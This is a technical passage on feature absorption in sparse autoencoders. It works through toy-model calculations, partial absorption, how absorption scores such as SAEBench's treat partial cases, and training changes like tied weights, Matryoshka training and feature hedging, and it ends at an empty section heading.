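When a parent and child feature always occur together, one latent along the sum of their directions reconstructs both with a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents. The second latent can then represent something else or stop activating. This resembles absorption in that one latent writes two directions, but no latent is left that fires for the parent only when the child is absent, because the parent never appears without the child.

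The merged latent also may not be a mistake. Any two vectors that sum to f₁ + f₂ would explain the data equally well, so the activations contain no information about the individual directions. A different penalty could favour two latents over one, but it could not determine which two are correct.

### A parent that never occurs without some child

A similar problem arises when a parent always comes with one of its children. Suppose a network represents "animal" as a direction of its own, but every animal in the training text is a dog, a cat or another specific kind. If each input has only one child, the inputs are

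f₀ + f₁, f₀ + f₂, …, f₀ + f_K

where f₀ is now the parent and the others are its K children. The absorbed dictionary has one latent for each of these sums. It costs √2 per input instead of 2, and the parent's latent never fires.

In the basic toy experiment, absorption saved 0.029 per input because the child was present on only 5% of inputs. If children covered all 25% of the inputs that contain the parent, the saving would be 0.25 × 0.586 = 0.146.

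The parent's direction again cannot be identified from these inputs alone, because there are K different sums but K + 1 directions. Subtracting a fixed vector from the parent's direction and adding it to every child's leaves all the sums unchanged. An autoencoder that produces one latent per child has arguably described the data correctly. The result looks like ordinary feature splitting. Dorrell treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which the parent's latent becomes a category for everything the specific latents don't cover, but here they cover every case.

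The data in Zhang and colleagues' theory have this form whenever a single child is active.

If the parent feature is present on every input, the decoder bias can add its direction without any L1 penalty. Including that direction in the children's latents then would not reduce the penalty.

### Mutually exclusive children

First letters are the clearest case of a parent feature with mutually exclusive children. The features "short" and "small" never occur on the same token, and their parent, "starts with S", also occurs on words that have no latent of their own.

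Every child can absorb the parent without interfering with the others. Each child's latent writes f₀ + fᵢ, rescaled to length 1, and the parent's latent fires only when the parent is present without any of these children. The reductions in the sparsity penalty add up across children. If the parent is present on 25% of inputs and five children account for 4% each, the parent's latent fires on 5% of inputs, a fifth of those it should detect.

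Without biases, the parent's latent needs an inhibitory weight of at least 1 for each absorbing child, for example

f₀ − f₁ − f₂ − … − f_K

The cosine between this encoder vector and the parent's direction is 1/√(K + 1), which is 0.71 for one child, 0.41 for five and 0.30 for ten. The decoder vector stays perfectly aligned with the parent's direction. Absorption also makes the siblings' decoder vectors more alike. Any two would be orthogonal in the intended dictionary, but they now have a cosine of 0.5 because they share the parent's direction.

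Exclusivity alone does not cause absorption. Categories such as "mammal" and "fish" never occur together, so without a shared parent direction, there are no inputs where absorption could reduce the sparsity penalty. In Dorrell's analysis, exclusive categories with orthogonal decoder vectors satisfy the condition on latents as long as some inputs belong to none of the categories. If at least half of the inputs belong to none, the categories satisfy the condition for any arrangement of the vectors.

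### Children that can occur together

"Comedy" and "French film" both imply "film", and a film can be both. If both latents have fully absorbed the parent, they write f₀ + f₁ and f₀ + f₂. On an input with both children, the reconstruction is

2f₀ + f₁ + f₂

which counts the parent twice. The parent's latent cannot correct this, because it would need an activation of −1. The best the autoencoder can do is to reduce both children's contributions to two-thirds of their usual size. The reconstruction then contains 4/3 of the parent and 2/3 of each child, which leaves a squared error of

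(1/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 1/3

No other choice of activations for these latents does better.

The two children's latents can also each absorb only part of the parent. Suppose each child's latent writes fᵢ + t·f₀, rescaled to length 1, where t is the share of the parent it supplies. When both children are present, the parent's latent has to supply the remaining 1 − 2t, which it can do without error as long as t is at most one-half. Above that, the squared error is (1 − 2t)²/(1 + 2t²).

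| Share t in each child's latent | L1 penalty, one child present | L1 penalty, both present | Squared error, both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.89 | 0.33 |

Letting each child absorb half of the parent lowers the penalty on every input that contains a child and causes no error, so overlap between siblings limits absorption but does not prevent it. If the two children are equally common, an equal split is also better than letting one absorb all of the parent and the other none, which would give an average penalty of 1.71 with one child present and 2.41 with both.

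Whether the share rises above one-half depends on how often the children occur together. As with near-implication, a small excess over one-half adds an error proportional to the square of the excess, while the sparsity penalty falls in proportion to the excess. For small λ, both latents absorb the parent fully once λ exceeds about three times the ratio of the probability that both children occur to the probability that exactly one does. If both occur a hundredth as often as exactly one, this threshold is λ ≈ 0.03. A spare latent for the combination of the parent and both children would remove the error.

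*Broken Latents* describes an autoencoder with signs of such a correction. Two children of the same parent could occur together, and each child's latent contained part of the parent and a negative component of the other child. The post suggests that the negative components offset the extra parent component when both latents fire. The calculation supports this, since reducing both activations to two-thirds requires an encoder weight of −1/3 on the sibling. The experiment is not a clean test, because the autoencoder had tied weights and only 5 latents for 20 features, with none available for the parent.

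The double counting depends on "film" having the same strength no matter how many of its children are active. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that each active child adds its own copy of the parent's direction. Two absorbing latents that are active together then reconstruct the input exactly, and siblings that co-occur absorb the parent as easily as siblings that never do.

To relate this assumption to a real model, they combined the activations of one to four single children in Pythia-160m and passed the results through a trained autoencoder. The response along the parent's direction rose with the number of children, with a rank correlation of 0.96 at layer 6. But they built these inputs from separate activations rather than from text that mentions several children at once. A network could just as well represent a French comedy as one film rather than two, and the experiment does not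 show which it does.

### The patterns compared

The table assumes an L1 penalty with small λ, fixed feature strengths and one latent per feature. "Separable" means every feature occurs alone on some input.

| Pattern | Separable | Dictionary with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent features | yes | One latent per feature, because the decoder bias cancels the incentive to tilt |
| Near-implication | yes | The child's latent tilts towards the parent, and absorption is full once λ reaches about 1.71·p₀₁/p₁₁ |
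| Strict implication | no | Full absorption for any positive λ |
| Two features always together | no | One latent for their sum |
| Parent never without one of its exclusive children | no | One latent per child that includes the parent, and no parent latent |
| Mutually exclusive children, parent sometimes alone | no | Every child's latent absorbs the parent fully, and the parent's latent fires only when no child is present |
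| Two children that can occur together | no | Each child's latent takes about half of the parent, or all of it if the children rarely overlap |
| Exclusive features without a shared parent | yes | One latent per feature, tilted very slightly apart |

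## How partial absorption differs from full absorption

In the runs with 5% exceptions, a weak penalty left the parent's latent firing on joint inputs, but less strongly than it should have. This partial absorption also occurs under strict implication when the parent's strength varies from input to input, as it probably does in a language model.

### Two quantities

Two quantities describe absorption on an input that contains both features. The absorbed amount, t, is how much of the parent's direction the child's latent adds to the reconstruction. If the child has strength 1, t is the parent component of that latent's decoder vector divided by its child component. The residual activation, r, is how strongly the parent's latent still fires. If the parent has strength m and the reconstruction is exact, the two latents together supply m, so

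r = m − t

This holds as long as t is no larger than m. Without absorption, t is 0 and r equals m. In partial absorption, r lies between 0 and m. In full absorption, r is 0 on every joint input.

When feature strengths are fixed, t and r determine each other, but this no longer holds when m varies. The decoder weights fix t once training ends, while r changes with each input, so the same dictionary can leave the parent's latent weak on some joint inputs and inactive on others. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish the latents a dictionary contains from those that fire on a given sample, and note that claims about the two are hard to reconcile.

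### The run with a varying parent

Chanin and colleagues repeated their four-feature experiment but let the parent's strength vary around 1. The child still never occurs without the parent. The table below gives their activations for four inputs and adds a prediction in the last column.

| Parent's strength m | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent | max(0, m − 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
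| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | – |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 | 0 |

On the first joint input, the parent's latent supplies 0.22 of the required 1.00, so the child's latent must supply the other 0.78. The child latent's activation independently confirms this figure. It should be √(1 + 0.78²), or 1.27, under the earlier correction for the decoder vector's length.

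The child's latent adds this 0.78 regardless of the parent's actual strength, and the parent's latent supplies only any strength above 0.78. When the parent's strength is 0.75, its latent supplies nothing, and the reconstruction contains about 0.03 too much of the parent, which gives a squared error below 0.001.

Chanin and colleagues describe the parent's latent as a correction. A single latent that writes both features cannot change their relative strengths, so the parent's latent adds back what is missing. The sparsity penalty is still much lower than when the features are kept separate. With both features at strength 1, the activations add up to 1.49, compared with 2 for the intended dictionary and 1.41 for full absorption. Partial absorption achieves 87% of the possible reduction on this input.

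Training stopped at δ = 0.78 on the earlier path between the two dictionaries. The weights look much like those of full absorption. The child's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.62 with the parent's direction, compared with the 0.71 that full absorption of a fixed-strength parent would give. The difference is clearer in the activations.

### Why the absorbed amount is near the low end of the range

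Suppose the parent's strength on joint inputs always lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The child's latent can write 0.8 of the parent on all of them without error, because the parent's latent can add the remaining 0 to 0.4. If the child's latent wrote 1.0, the average strength, the reconstruction would contain too much of the parent on half of the inputs. The parent's latent cannot subtract this excess because activations are never negative, so the absorbed amount stays near the low end of the range.

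It does not stop exactly at the lowest strength. Just above that point, the excess is small and affects few inputs, while the L1 penalty keeps falling. For small λ, the best t satisfies

2·E[max(0, t − m)] = λ·(P(m > t) − t/√(1 + t²))

where the average and the probability are over joint inputs. The left side is the rate at which the squared error grows with t. On the right, the parent's latent weakens wherever it is still on, and the child's latent grows more slowly in exchange. (The formula assumes that the child's latent does not react to the parent's strength, which is nearly true in the run.) For strengths spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 and λ = 0.005, the solution is about 0.82.

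If the child's strength varies too, the extent of absorption depends on the ratio of the parent's strength to the child's. With the parent fixed at 1 and the child between 0.8 and 1.2, the lowest ratio is 1/1.2, or 0.83. A child's latent that writes the features in this ratio supplies all of the parent when the child is strongest and two-thirds of it when the child is weakest. If both strengths rise and fall in proportion, the ratio is constant and absorption can be full.

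### A standard deviation or a variance of 0.1

The two accounts of the experiment differ on how much the parent feature's strength varies. Chanin and colleagues give a variance of 0.1 in their paper, while *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives a standard deviation of 0.1. A variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of about 0.32, more than three times as large.

The activations fit the blog post's version better. If the strengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives an absorbed amount of 0.78 for λ = 0.003 and 0.80 for λ = 0.005. With a variance of 0.1 and λ = 0.005, it gives only about 0.3, because the parent is weak on many more of the joint inputs. With that variance, reaching 0.78 would take a λ of roughly 0.6.

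The coefficient is also uncertain. The paper's basic setting of 3 × 10⁻⁵ would give an absorbed amount of about 0.65, less than the amount in either account. The blog post used 0.005 for its first run with exceptions and may have used it here too.

The blog post's activations differ slightly from the paper's but follow the same pattern. For the same three joint inputs, the parent's latent has activations of 0.20, 0.10 and 0, which implies an absorbed amount of 0.80. However, the child's latent has an activation of 1.37, which by the length calculation corresponds to 0.94 units of the parent, and the parent's latent has an activation of 1.14 when the parent occurs alone at strength 1. A decoder bias of about −0.14 along the parent's direction would reconcile these numbers, since 0.94 − 0.14 = 0.80 and 1.14 − 0.14 = 1.00.

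### Telling varying strengths from imperfect implication

A parent's latent that reads 0.67 where it should read 1 could have either cause. Other inputs can distinguish them.

| What to look at | Varying parent strength | Imperfect implication, fixed strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent across joint inputs | Many values, including zero for the weakest parents | One reduced value, such as 0.67 |
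| Child's latent when the parent is absent | Never fires | Fires slightly less than on joint inputs, such as 0.95 against 1.05 |
| Parent's direction in the reconstruction when the parent is absent | None | Some, about 0.30 in the same run |

The clearest sign is a child's latent that fires without the parent, which varying strengths alone cannot produce.

One can also plot the activation of the parent's latent against the parent's true strength. If the strengths vary, inputs with the parent alone lie on a line through the origin, while joint inputs lie on a parallel line that is lower by t and flattens out at zero. The true strength is unknown in a language model, but a probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, can estimate it. The component of an activation vector along the probe's direction measures how much of the concept is present.

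A researcher who can retrain the autoencoder can also test for the difference by lowering λ towards zero. This removes the absorption if strengths are fixed and the implication has 5% exceptions. If the implication is strict and the parent's strength never falls below 0.8, a strength of at least 0.8 is still absorbed, however small λ becomes.

Exceptions are an extreme case of varying strength, in which the parent's strength is sometimes zero while the child is present. Real features may combine exceptions with other variation in strength, so they may show signs of both. Siblings that can occur together produce a different pattern. If each of two children's latents absorbs half of the parent, the parent's latent activates at 0.5 when one child is present and 0 when both are, even though every feature's strength is fixed.

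### Consequences for reading the latents

Partial absorption leaves the parent latent active but too weak, whereas full absorption makes it inactive. In the varied run, a parent of strength 1 appears as 0.22.

Partial absorption also distorts comparisons between inputs. When the parent's strength falls by 10%, from 1.00 to 0.90, the latent's activation falls by 45%, from 0.22 to 0.12. Interventions on the latent also have less effect than expected. Setting it to zero on the first joint input removes 0.22 of the parent from the reconstruction and leaves 0.78.

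A threshold can turn partial absorption into full absorption. If the parent's latent counted as active only above 0.5, it would still detect a parent of strength 1 that occurs alone. On joint inputs, the parent's strength would have to exceed 1.28. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 0.3% of joint inputs would pass, compared with 98.5% if any positive activation counts. The threshold may be part of a monitoring rule or of the autoencoder itself, as in JumpReLU. TopK has a similar effect. Partial absorption does not lower an exact L0 penalty.

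Recall can therefore miss partial absorption almost entirely. In their synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero. By that rule, the parent's latent in the varied run would have a recall of about 99.7% over all inputs that contain the parent, even though it loses more than three-quarters of its strength on a typical joint input.

### How absorption scores treat partial cases

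Chanin and colleagues designed their score for language models to count only clear cases. They first find the one or few latents that best predict a given first letter, then look for tokens on which all of these latents are off but a probe still detects the letter. Such a token counts as absorbed if switching off one latent hurts the model's spelling far more than switching off any other, and if that latent's direction overlaps at least slightly with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly classifies as starting with the letter.

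The absorption score excludes any token on which a main latent fires, even at 0.01. In the varied run, the score could count the input with a parent strength of 0.75 but not those at 0.90 and 1.00. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that the score misses absorption when main latents fire weakly or when several latents share it, and they call it a conservative baseline.

A relaxed version of the metric, described in an appendix to the paper, measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction, as a share of the amount in the model's activation. The main latents may contribute up to a limit τ_m, and the absorbing latents must contribute more than a second limit. Setting τ_m to zero restores the requirement that the main latents be off. The paper favors the relaxed version for estimating the overall level of absorption, and the strict one for testing whether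 a main latent still works as a classifier. Using the strict version this way assumes that any positive activation counts as a detection.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, also replaced the spelling experiment by measuring latents' contributions along the probe's direction. Its beta version still scored absorption as yes or no. It counted absorption only on tokens that the main latents failed to classify and where another latent supplied at least 40% of the probe's direction.

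The published version, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), gives each token a fraction instead:

score = absorbing contribution / (absorbing contribution + main contribution)

A token scores zero if the main latents supply as much of the probe's direction as the model's activation contains. The change came after an inspection of individual cases. In some autoencoders, most absorption involved a main latent that still fired weakly, several absorbing latents, or both.

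The scores on the toy runs compare as follows, with a probe that points exactly along the parent's direction. The relaxed version uses τ_m = 0.15 as an example.

| Joint input | Main latents must be off | Relaxed, τ_m = 0.15 | Fractional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied run, m = 1.00 | not counted | not counted | 0.78 |
| Varied run, m = 0.90 | not counted | counted | 0.87 |
| Varied run, m = 0.75 | counted | counted | 1.00 |
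| 5% exceptions, parent's latent at 0.67 | not counted | not counted | 0.33 |

Over all joint inputs in the varied run, the fractional score would average about 0.79, while the strict score could count at most 1.5% of them as absorbed. The same dictionary therefore appears to have severe absorption under the fractional score and almost none under the strict score.

The fractional score can overstate absorption. Karvonen and colleagues set its thresholds so that any latent outside the main set counts as absorbing if it contributes positively to the probe's direction. Suppose the main latent supplies 0.95 of the direction and twenty unrelated latents supply 0.01 each. The score is then 0.20/1.15, or 0.17, even though no latent has absorbed anything substantial. Negative contributions do not count, so they cannot cancel the positive ones.

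Papers that cite the benchmark measure absorption in different ways. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses the beta version's 40% requirement and considers only tokens where the main latents fail. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists the average absorbed fraction and full absorption as separate outputs. *Feature Hedging* identifies the fraction as the metric that detects partial absorption.

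*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) reports both kinds of score with stricter thresholds. The fractional score allows up to three absorbing latents. Each must have a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must supply at least 40% of the probe's direction. The full score requires every main latent to be below 10⁻⁸ and a single other latent to supply 40%, but that latent's cosine need only be 0.025. Both scores would be zero for the run with 5% exceptions, where the child's latent supplies only 33% of the parent.

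For TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with an L0 of 60, Dalili and Mahdavi report 11.6% fractional and 22.0% full absorption of first letters. If both scores used the same thresholds, the fractional score could not be lower, because a fully absorbed token scores 1 on both. The fractional score's stricter cosine requirement is a likely reason for the difference, since Chanin and colleagues found that absorbing latents typically have cosines of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Subtracting one score from the other therefore does not give the amount of partial absorption.

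The order is reversed for a published L1 autoencoder on the language model Mistral-7B, with 66.1% fractional and 17.0% full absorption. This would be expected if an L1 penalty rewards partial absorption and a cap does not. But TopK has a similar gap on concept families such as months, with 54.3% fractional and 20.6% full absorption at an L0 of 240, so the type of sparsity cannot be the whole explanation.

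Scores that can detect partial absorption depend on contributions along a probe's direction, but a contribution does not prove that the model uses it. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, by independent researcher Jakub Dvořák, compares a contribution-based score with the original spelling-style experiment, which switches latents off, on a different property, whether a token is capitalised. The contribution-based score gave a rate of 0.12, against 0.03 for random directions, while the experiment found no absorption in 727 tokens on Gemma-2-2B or 273 on Gemma-2-9B. The effect is small and rests on one property. The experiment also has a limitation. In Dvořák's tests on first letters, its rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as the model became better at the task, while the contribution-based score stayed near 0.60.

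## Which changes to the training objective remove the incentive

Absorption depends on three properties of ordinary training. The parent's latent can switch off on inputs that contain both features without changing what it writes on other inputs, the child's latent can supply the parent's missing contribution without adding any error, and the sparsity penalty falls as a result. If this explanation is right, removing any one of these properties should reduce absorption. Researchers have tried several changes to the objective that do this, and most reduce absorption but introduce a different error.

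### Tied weights

Absorption produces a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Tied weights rule this out by making the two vectors the same. If the parent's latent has the vector f₁, its activation is the same on "snake" and "short", because f₁·f₁ = f₁·(f₁ + f₂) = 1, and a bias shifts both activations equally. To respond less to "short", the latent's vector would need a negative component along the child feature f₂, and the latent would then also add that component to the reconstruction whenever it fires.

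*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the encoder and decoder weights restores the true features in the basic four-feature model, and also when ten features share nine dimensions, although the squared error is not zero in the second case. With untied weights, an encoder vector can change to cancel its overlap with other features, but with tied weights the same change would also alter the latent's decoder vector.

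Tied weights do not remove the incentive in every case. Consider the tied vectors

w₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

w₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

With the rotated dictionary, only the second latent fires on "short", with activation √2. On "snake", both latents fire at 0.71, and their child components cancel in the sum. The reconstruction is exact on both inputs, and the L1 penalty is 1.41 on each. The intended dictionary has a penalty of 2 on "short" and 1 on "snake". The rotated dictionary's penalty is therefore lower on "short", where parent and child occur together, and higher on "snake", where the parent occurs alone. Its expected penalty is lower only if the child accompanies the parent more than 41% of the time.

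In the basic toy model the figure is 20%, so the intended dictionary has the lower penalty, 0.30 versus 0.35. The intended dictionary is also a local minimum when the weights are tied, because even a slight rotation makes the second latent fire on "snake".

Tying the weights also prevents the autoencoder from using spare latents to represent combinations of features. In the *Broken Latents* experiment with eight latents and four independent features, the untied autoencoder learned a latent for a combination of features, while the tied one learned the four features and left the other latents dead. The tied autoencoder also recovered a parent feature and two child features when it had more latents than features.

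### Tied weights with too few latents

The same post responds to the disappointing finding that tied JumpReLU autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed patterns that resembled absorption. A language model probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents, so the post examines how tied weights behave when there are fewer latents than features.

The data had 20 orthogonal features. From the first feature to the last, strength fell from 20 to 1 and firing rate rose to 0.3. The autoencoder had five latents. Leaving out a feature increases the loss by its firing rate times its squared strength, and this product is largest for features 4 to 8. When the features were independent, tied and untied autoencoders both learned exactly those five.

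Feature 12 then became the parent of features 5 and 7. It was not important enough to get its own latent, and the latents for its two children each took on part of its direction. Tied weights cannot prevent this, because there is no parent latent to switch off. The parent is present whenever a child is, so adding some of the parent's direction to the child's latent reduces the reconstruction error, which explains the result without the sparsity penalty.

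Each child's latent also had a negative component along its sibling's feature, because the five vectors were still orthogonal to one another. If the two vectors are f₅ + a·f₁₂ − b·f₇ and f₇ + a·f₁₂ − b·f₅ before rescaling, their dot product is a² − 2b, which is zero when b = a²/2.

The mixed latents are recognisable from their activations. The three clean latents each had a histogram with one peak, while the two mixed ones each had four. The peaks correspond to the four possible inputs: the parent alone, the parent with the sibling, the parent with the latent's own child, and all three. If a = 0.4, for example, the latent for feature 7 would have activations of about 3.0, 1.9, 15.0 and 13.9 on these inputs.

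*Broken Latents* proposes a remedy based on this gap. Training tracks each latent's recent maximum activation and sets a threshold at 70% of it. When a latent fires below its threshold, an additional loss pushes its vector to be orthogonal to the input. In the example, this penalises the two weak activations, which come from the parent, but not the two strong ones. With this loss, the autoencoder again learned features 4 to 8 cleanly.

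The additional loss worked less well when the parent was feature 6, the most important feature. Without the loss, two latents represented mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7. With it, features 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 each had a clean latent, but no latent represented feature 6. The result was similar when the 20 features shared 19 dimensions. The method has not worked well in language models so far, possibly because the peaks there overlap.

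### Matryoshka training

In a Matryoshka autoencoder, silencing the parent's latent raises the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and required each of several nested subsets to reconstruct the input on its own. The smallest subset might contain the first 2,048 latents, the next the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss is the sum of the losses for all subsets.

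If the inner subset in the two-feature example contains only the parent's latent, it has to reconstruct f₁ + f₂ on "short" without the child's latent.

| Dictionary | Inner reconstruction of "short" | What is missing | Inner squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | f₁ | f₂ | 1 |
| Absorbed | 0 | f₁ + f₂ | 2 |

Full absorption therefore adds a squared error of 1 on every joint input. With an L1 penalty, it reduces the penalty by 0.59λ in the full dictionary and by another λ in the inner subset, where the only latent is now off. For small λ, these reductions are much smaller than the added error.

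A slight absorption still lowers the loss. If the parent's latent loses δ of its activation on joint inputs, the inner error rises by δ², while the penalty falls roughly in proportion to δ. Let β be the weight of the inner loss relative to the full one. The best δ is then about

λ(1 + β)/(2β)

With equal weights this is λ, so at λ = 0.1 the parent's latent fires at about 0.9 instead of 0. Half of the missing 0.1 is the ordinary shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in any latent. Nested training thus has the same effect as exceptions to the implication, because it adds an error that grows with the square of the absorbed amount, and absorption disappears as λ approaches zero.

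The protection requires a subset boundary between the two latents. If the parent's and child's latents enter at the same level, every subset contains both or neither, and the original incentive remains.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka autoencoder on a tree of features in 20 dimensions, with 20 latents and an average of 1.23 active features per input. At each training step they drew ten subset sizes at random, always including the full dictionary. The parent latents in an ordinary autoencoder had the usual gaps, but those in the Matryoshka autoencoder stayed on when child features were present, and its decoder vectors matched the true features apart from small leftover components.

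They then trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents and five nested levels on Gemma-2-2B. The results on first letters at an L0 of 40 are below.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed slightly worse, which Bussmann and colleagues expected because absorption lets an autoencoder reconstruct more with the same number of active latents. Training also took about 50% longer. On small models that play chess and Othello, where the board state provides known features, Matryoshka autoencoders did no better than other types.

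In the ablations, three levels gave more absorption than five, and ten gave slightly less than five, as one would expect if each boundary protects the pairs it separates. Ten levels also made the latents harder to interpret and the reconstructions less useful to the language model. Another variant, which stopped the losses of larger subsets from adjusting the latents of smaller ones, reduced absorption further at low L0 but did worse on several other measures.

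Giving the inner levels less weight increased absorption. The earlier BatchTopK example with 12 features shows how this can happen. With a cap of 2, full absorption removed an expected error of 0.14. If an inner subset contains only the parent's latent, absorption adds an error of 1 to that subset's reconstruction on the 24% of inputs that contain the child. Absorption then raises the total loss at equal weights but lowers it if the inner subset's relative weight, β, is below 0.14/0.24, or about 0.58.

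### Feature hedging

The calculation in the table assumed that the inner latent represents the parent alone. *Broken Latents* tested this assumption by training a single latent on data with a parent, two children and an independent feature. The latent learned the parent with both children mixed in, but not the independent feature. A narrow autoencoder can therefore avoid absorption and still misrepresent the parent.

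*Feature Hedging* studies this effect, in which a latent mixes in correlated features that have no latent of their own. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrower dictionaries, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse in wider ones.

The size of the mixture follows from a short calculation. Let the single latent have the vector cosα·f₁ + sinα·f₂, and let it reconstruct each input as well as this direction allows. The expected squared error is

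p₁₀·sin²α + p₁₁·(1 − sin2α)

The first term grows with α², because "snake" now comes out with some of the child's direction. The second falls in proportion to α, because "short" comes out better. Some mixing therefore always lowers the error, and the best angle satisfies

tan2α = 2p₁₁/p₁₀

With the paper's probabilities, p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20, the angle is 13.3°, and the child's component is 0.24 times the parent's. This agrees with the trained autoencoder, where the ratio was about a quarter in both the encoder and decoder. The mixing reduces the expected error from 0.050 to 0.038.

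When the parent occurs much more often without the child than with it, the formula gives a small angle, close to p₁₁/p₁₀, so hedging is mild. *Broken Latents* raises the same possibility for language models but notes that nobody knows how often their true features occur.

Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. In *Feature Hedging*, an autoencoder's single latent included part of a positively correlated feature when the L1 penalty was weak. When the features were anti-correlated, the latent included a negative component of the other feature. With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features in both cases.

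The paper measures hedging in language models by adding 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder and continuing training. It also trains a copy without the new latents on the same text. If the old latents had mixed in features that the new ones now represent, their decoder vectors should lose those components. The score is the part of the change in the old latents' decoder vectors that lies in the directions of the new latents, minus the part in random directions.

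On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, though some remained at 65,536. The smallest level in Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoder has 2,048 latents, so it falls in the range where hedging is strong.

### Balancing the two errors

A Matryoshka autoencoder hedges less than a single latent does, because the full dictionary also has to reconstruct "snake". If the parent's latent includes some of the child's direction, the child's latent cannot subtract it, since activations are never negative. For small λ, the best angle in the two-feature example satisfies

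tan2α = (2p₁₁/p₁₀) · β/(1 + β)

With equal weights the angle is 7.0°, about half of what it is for the single latent.

Hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes a "balance" Matryoshka autoencoder, which weights the inner loss by a coefficient β chosen so that the two effects cancel. In its toy model, the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and each of three children on 15% of those. The parent's latent showed absorption with β = 0 and hedging when only the inner loss acted on it (in effect an infinite β). With β = 0.25, the latent was nearly perfect.

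To first order in λ, the two components of the encoder are

- hedging: + (p₁₁/p₁₀) · β/(1 + β)
- absorption: − λ/(2β)

Here p₁₀ is the probability that the parent occurs without a given child. The first component depends on how common that child is and the second does not, so a single β can balance all the children only if they are equally common.

The paper found this limit by experiment, with children present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's occurrences. The best single β was about 0.17, which left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one. The formulas predict the same pattern. If β = 0.25 exactly balances the 15% children in the first experiment, λ must be about 0.018. With that λ, β = 0.17 balances a child present 26% of the time, so rarer children are absorbed and more common ones are hedged. The paper suggests learning a separate balance for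 each latent.

It also trained balanced autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, with five levels from 128 to 32,768 latents and ten random seeds per setting. The outermost level had weight 1, and each inner level's weight was the weight of the level just outside it times a constant multiplier. A multiplier of about 0.75 did better than either 0 (an ordinary autoencoder) or 1 (standard Matryoshka) on feature splitting, on detecting concepts with few latents, and on removing one concept without affecting others, and absorption stayed low.

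Bussmann and colleagues recommend equal weights, unlike *Feature Hedging*, but the two papers' measurements are compatible. Bussmann and colleagues found that lower inner weights worsened both absorption and results on a test that removes a spurious correlation, such as that between gender and profession. In *Feature Hedging*, higher multipliers also gave better results on the spurious-correlation test. The recommendations differ mainly because *Feature Hedging* emphasises measures that hedging should harm.

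### Penalties on similar decoder vectors

The parent's and child's decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the absorbed dictionary but are orthogonal in the intended one. An obvious remedy is to penalise this similarity. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), for example, adds the squared dot products between all pairs of decoder vectors to the loss.

If this penalty has weight μ, tilting the child's decoder vector by θ towards the parent's adds μ·sin²θ to the loss. For a small tilt, the L1 term falls by about λp₁₁θ. As with Matryoshka training, the added penalty grows quadratically with the tilt, while the L1 reduction grows linearly. The best tilt is about λp₁₁/(2μ), and absorption is full only if μ is below 0.59λp₁₁. In the basic toy experiment this threshold is about 9 × 10⁻⁷, so a very weak penalty would be enough to prevent full absorption.

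The drawback is that the penalty also distorts features whose true directions overlap. If a rare feature occurs with probability p and has cosine similarity c with another feature, the penalty rotates its decoder vector away from its true direction by about μc/p. Rarer features are distorted more because errors on rare inputs contribute less to the loss, while the penalty weights every pair equally.

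*C²R* (2026) makes a related objection to OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder vectors uniformly. To protect rare features, the *C²R* penalty depends on the latents' activations as well as the similarity of their decoder vectors. The paper finds that adding this penalty to OrtSAE improves it further.

Orthogonal latents can also be incorrect. The mixed latents in the five-latent experiment were already orthogonal, so a penalty on similarity would not have changed them.

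*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a different orthogonality term in a two-level autoencoder, pushing each top-level latent's encoder vector to be orthogonal to the decoder vectors of the other top-level latents. This term alone could not prevent absorption between two top-level latents, because the absorbed dictionary already satisfies it. The parent's encoder vector f₁ − f₂ is orthogonal to the child's decoder vector, which points along f₁ + f₂, and the child's encoder vector f₂ is orthogonal to the parent's decoder vector f₁. The paper's loss also penalises the error of the top level's reconstruction alone. That term resembles Matryoshka training and is more likely to protect parents from absorption by lower-level children.

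### Encoders that choose latents one at a time

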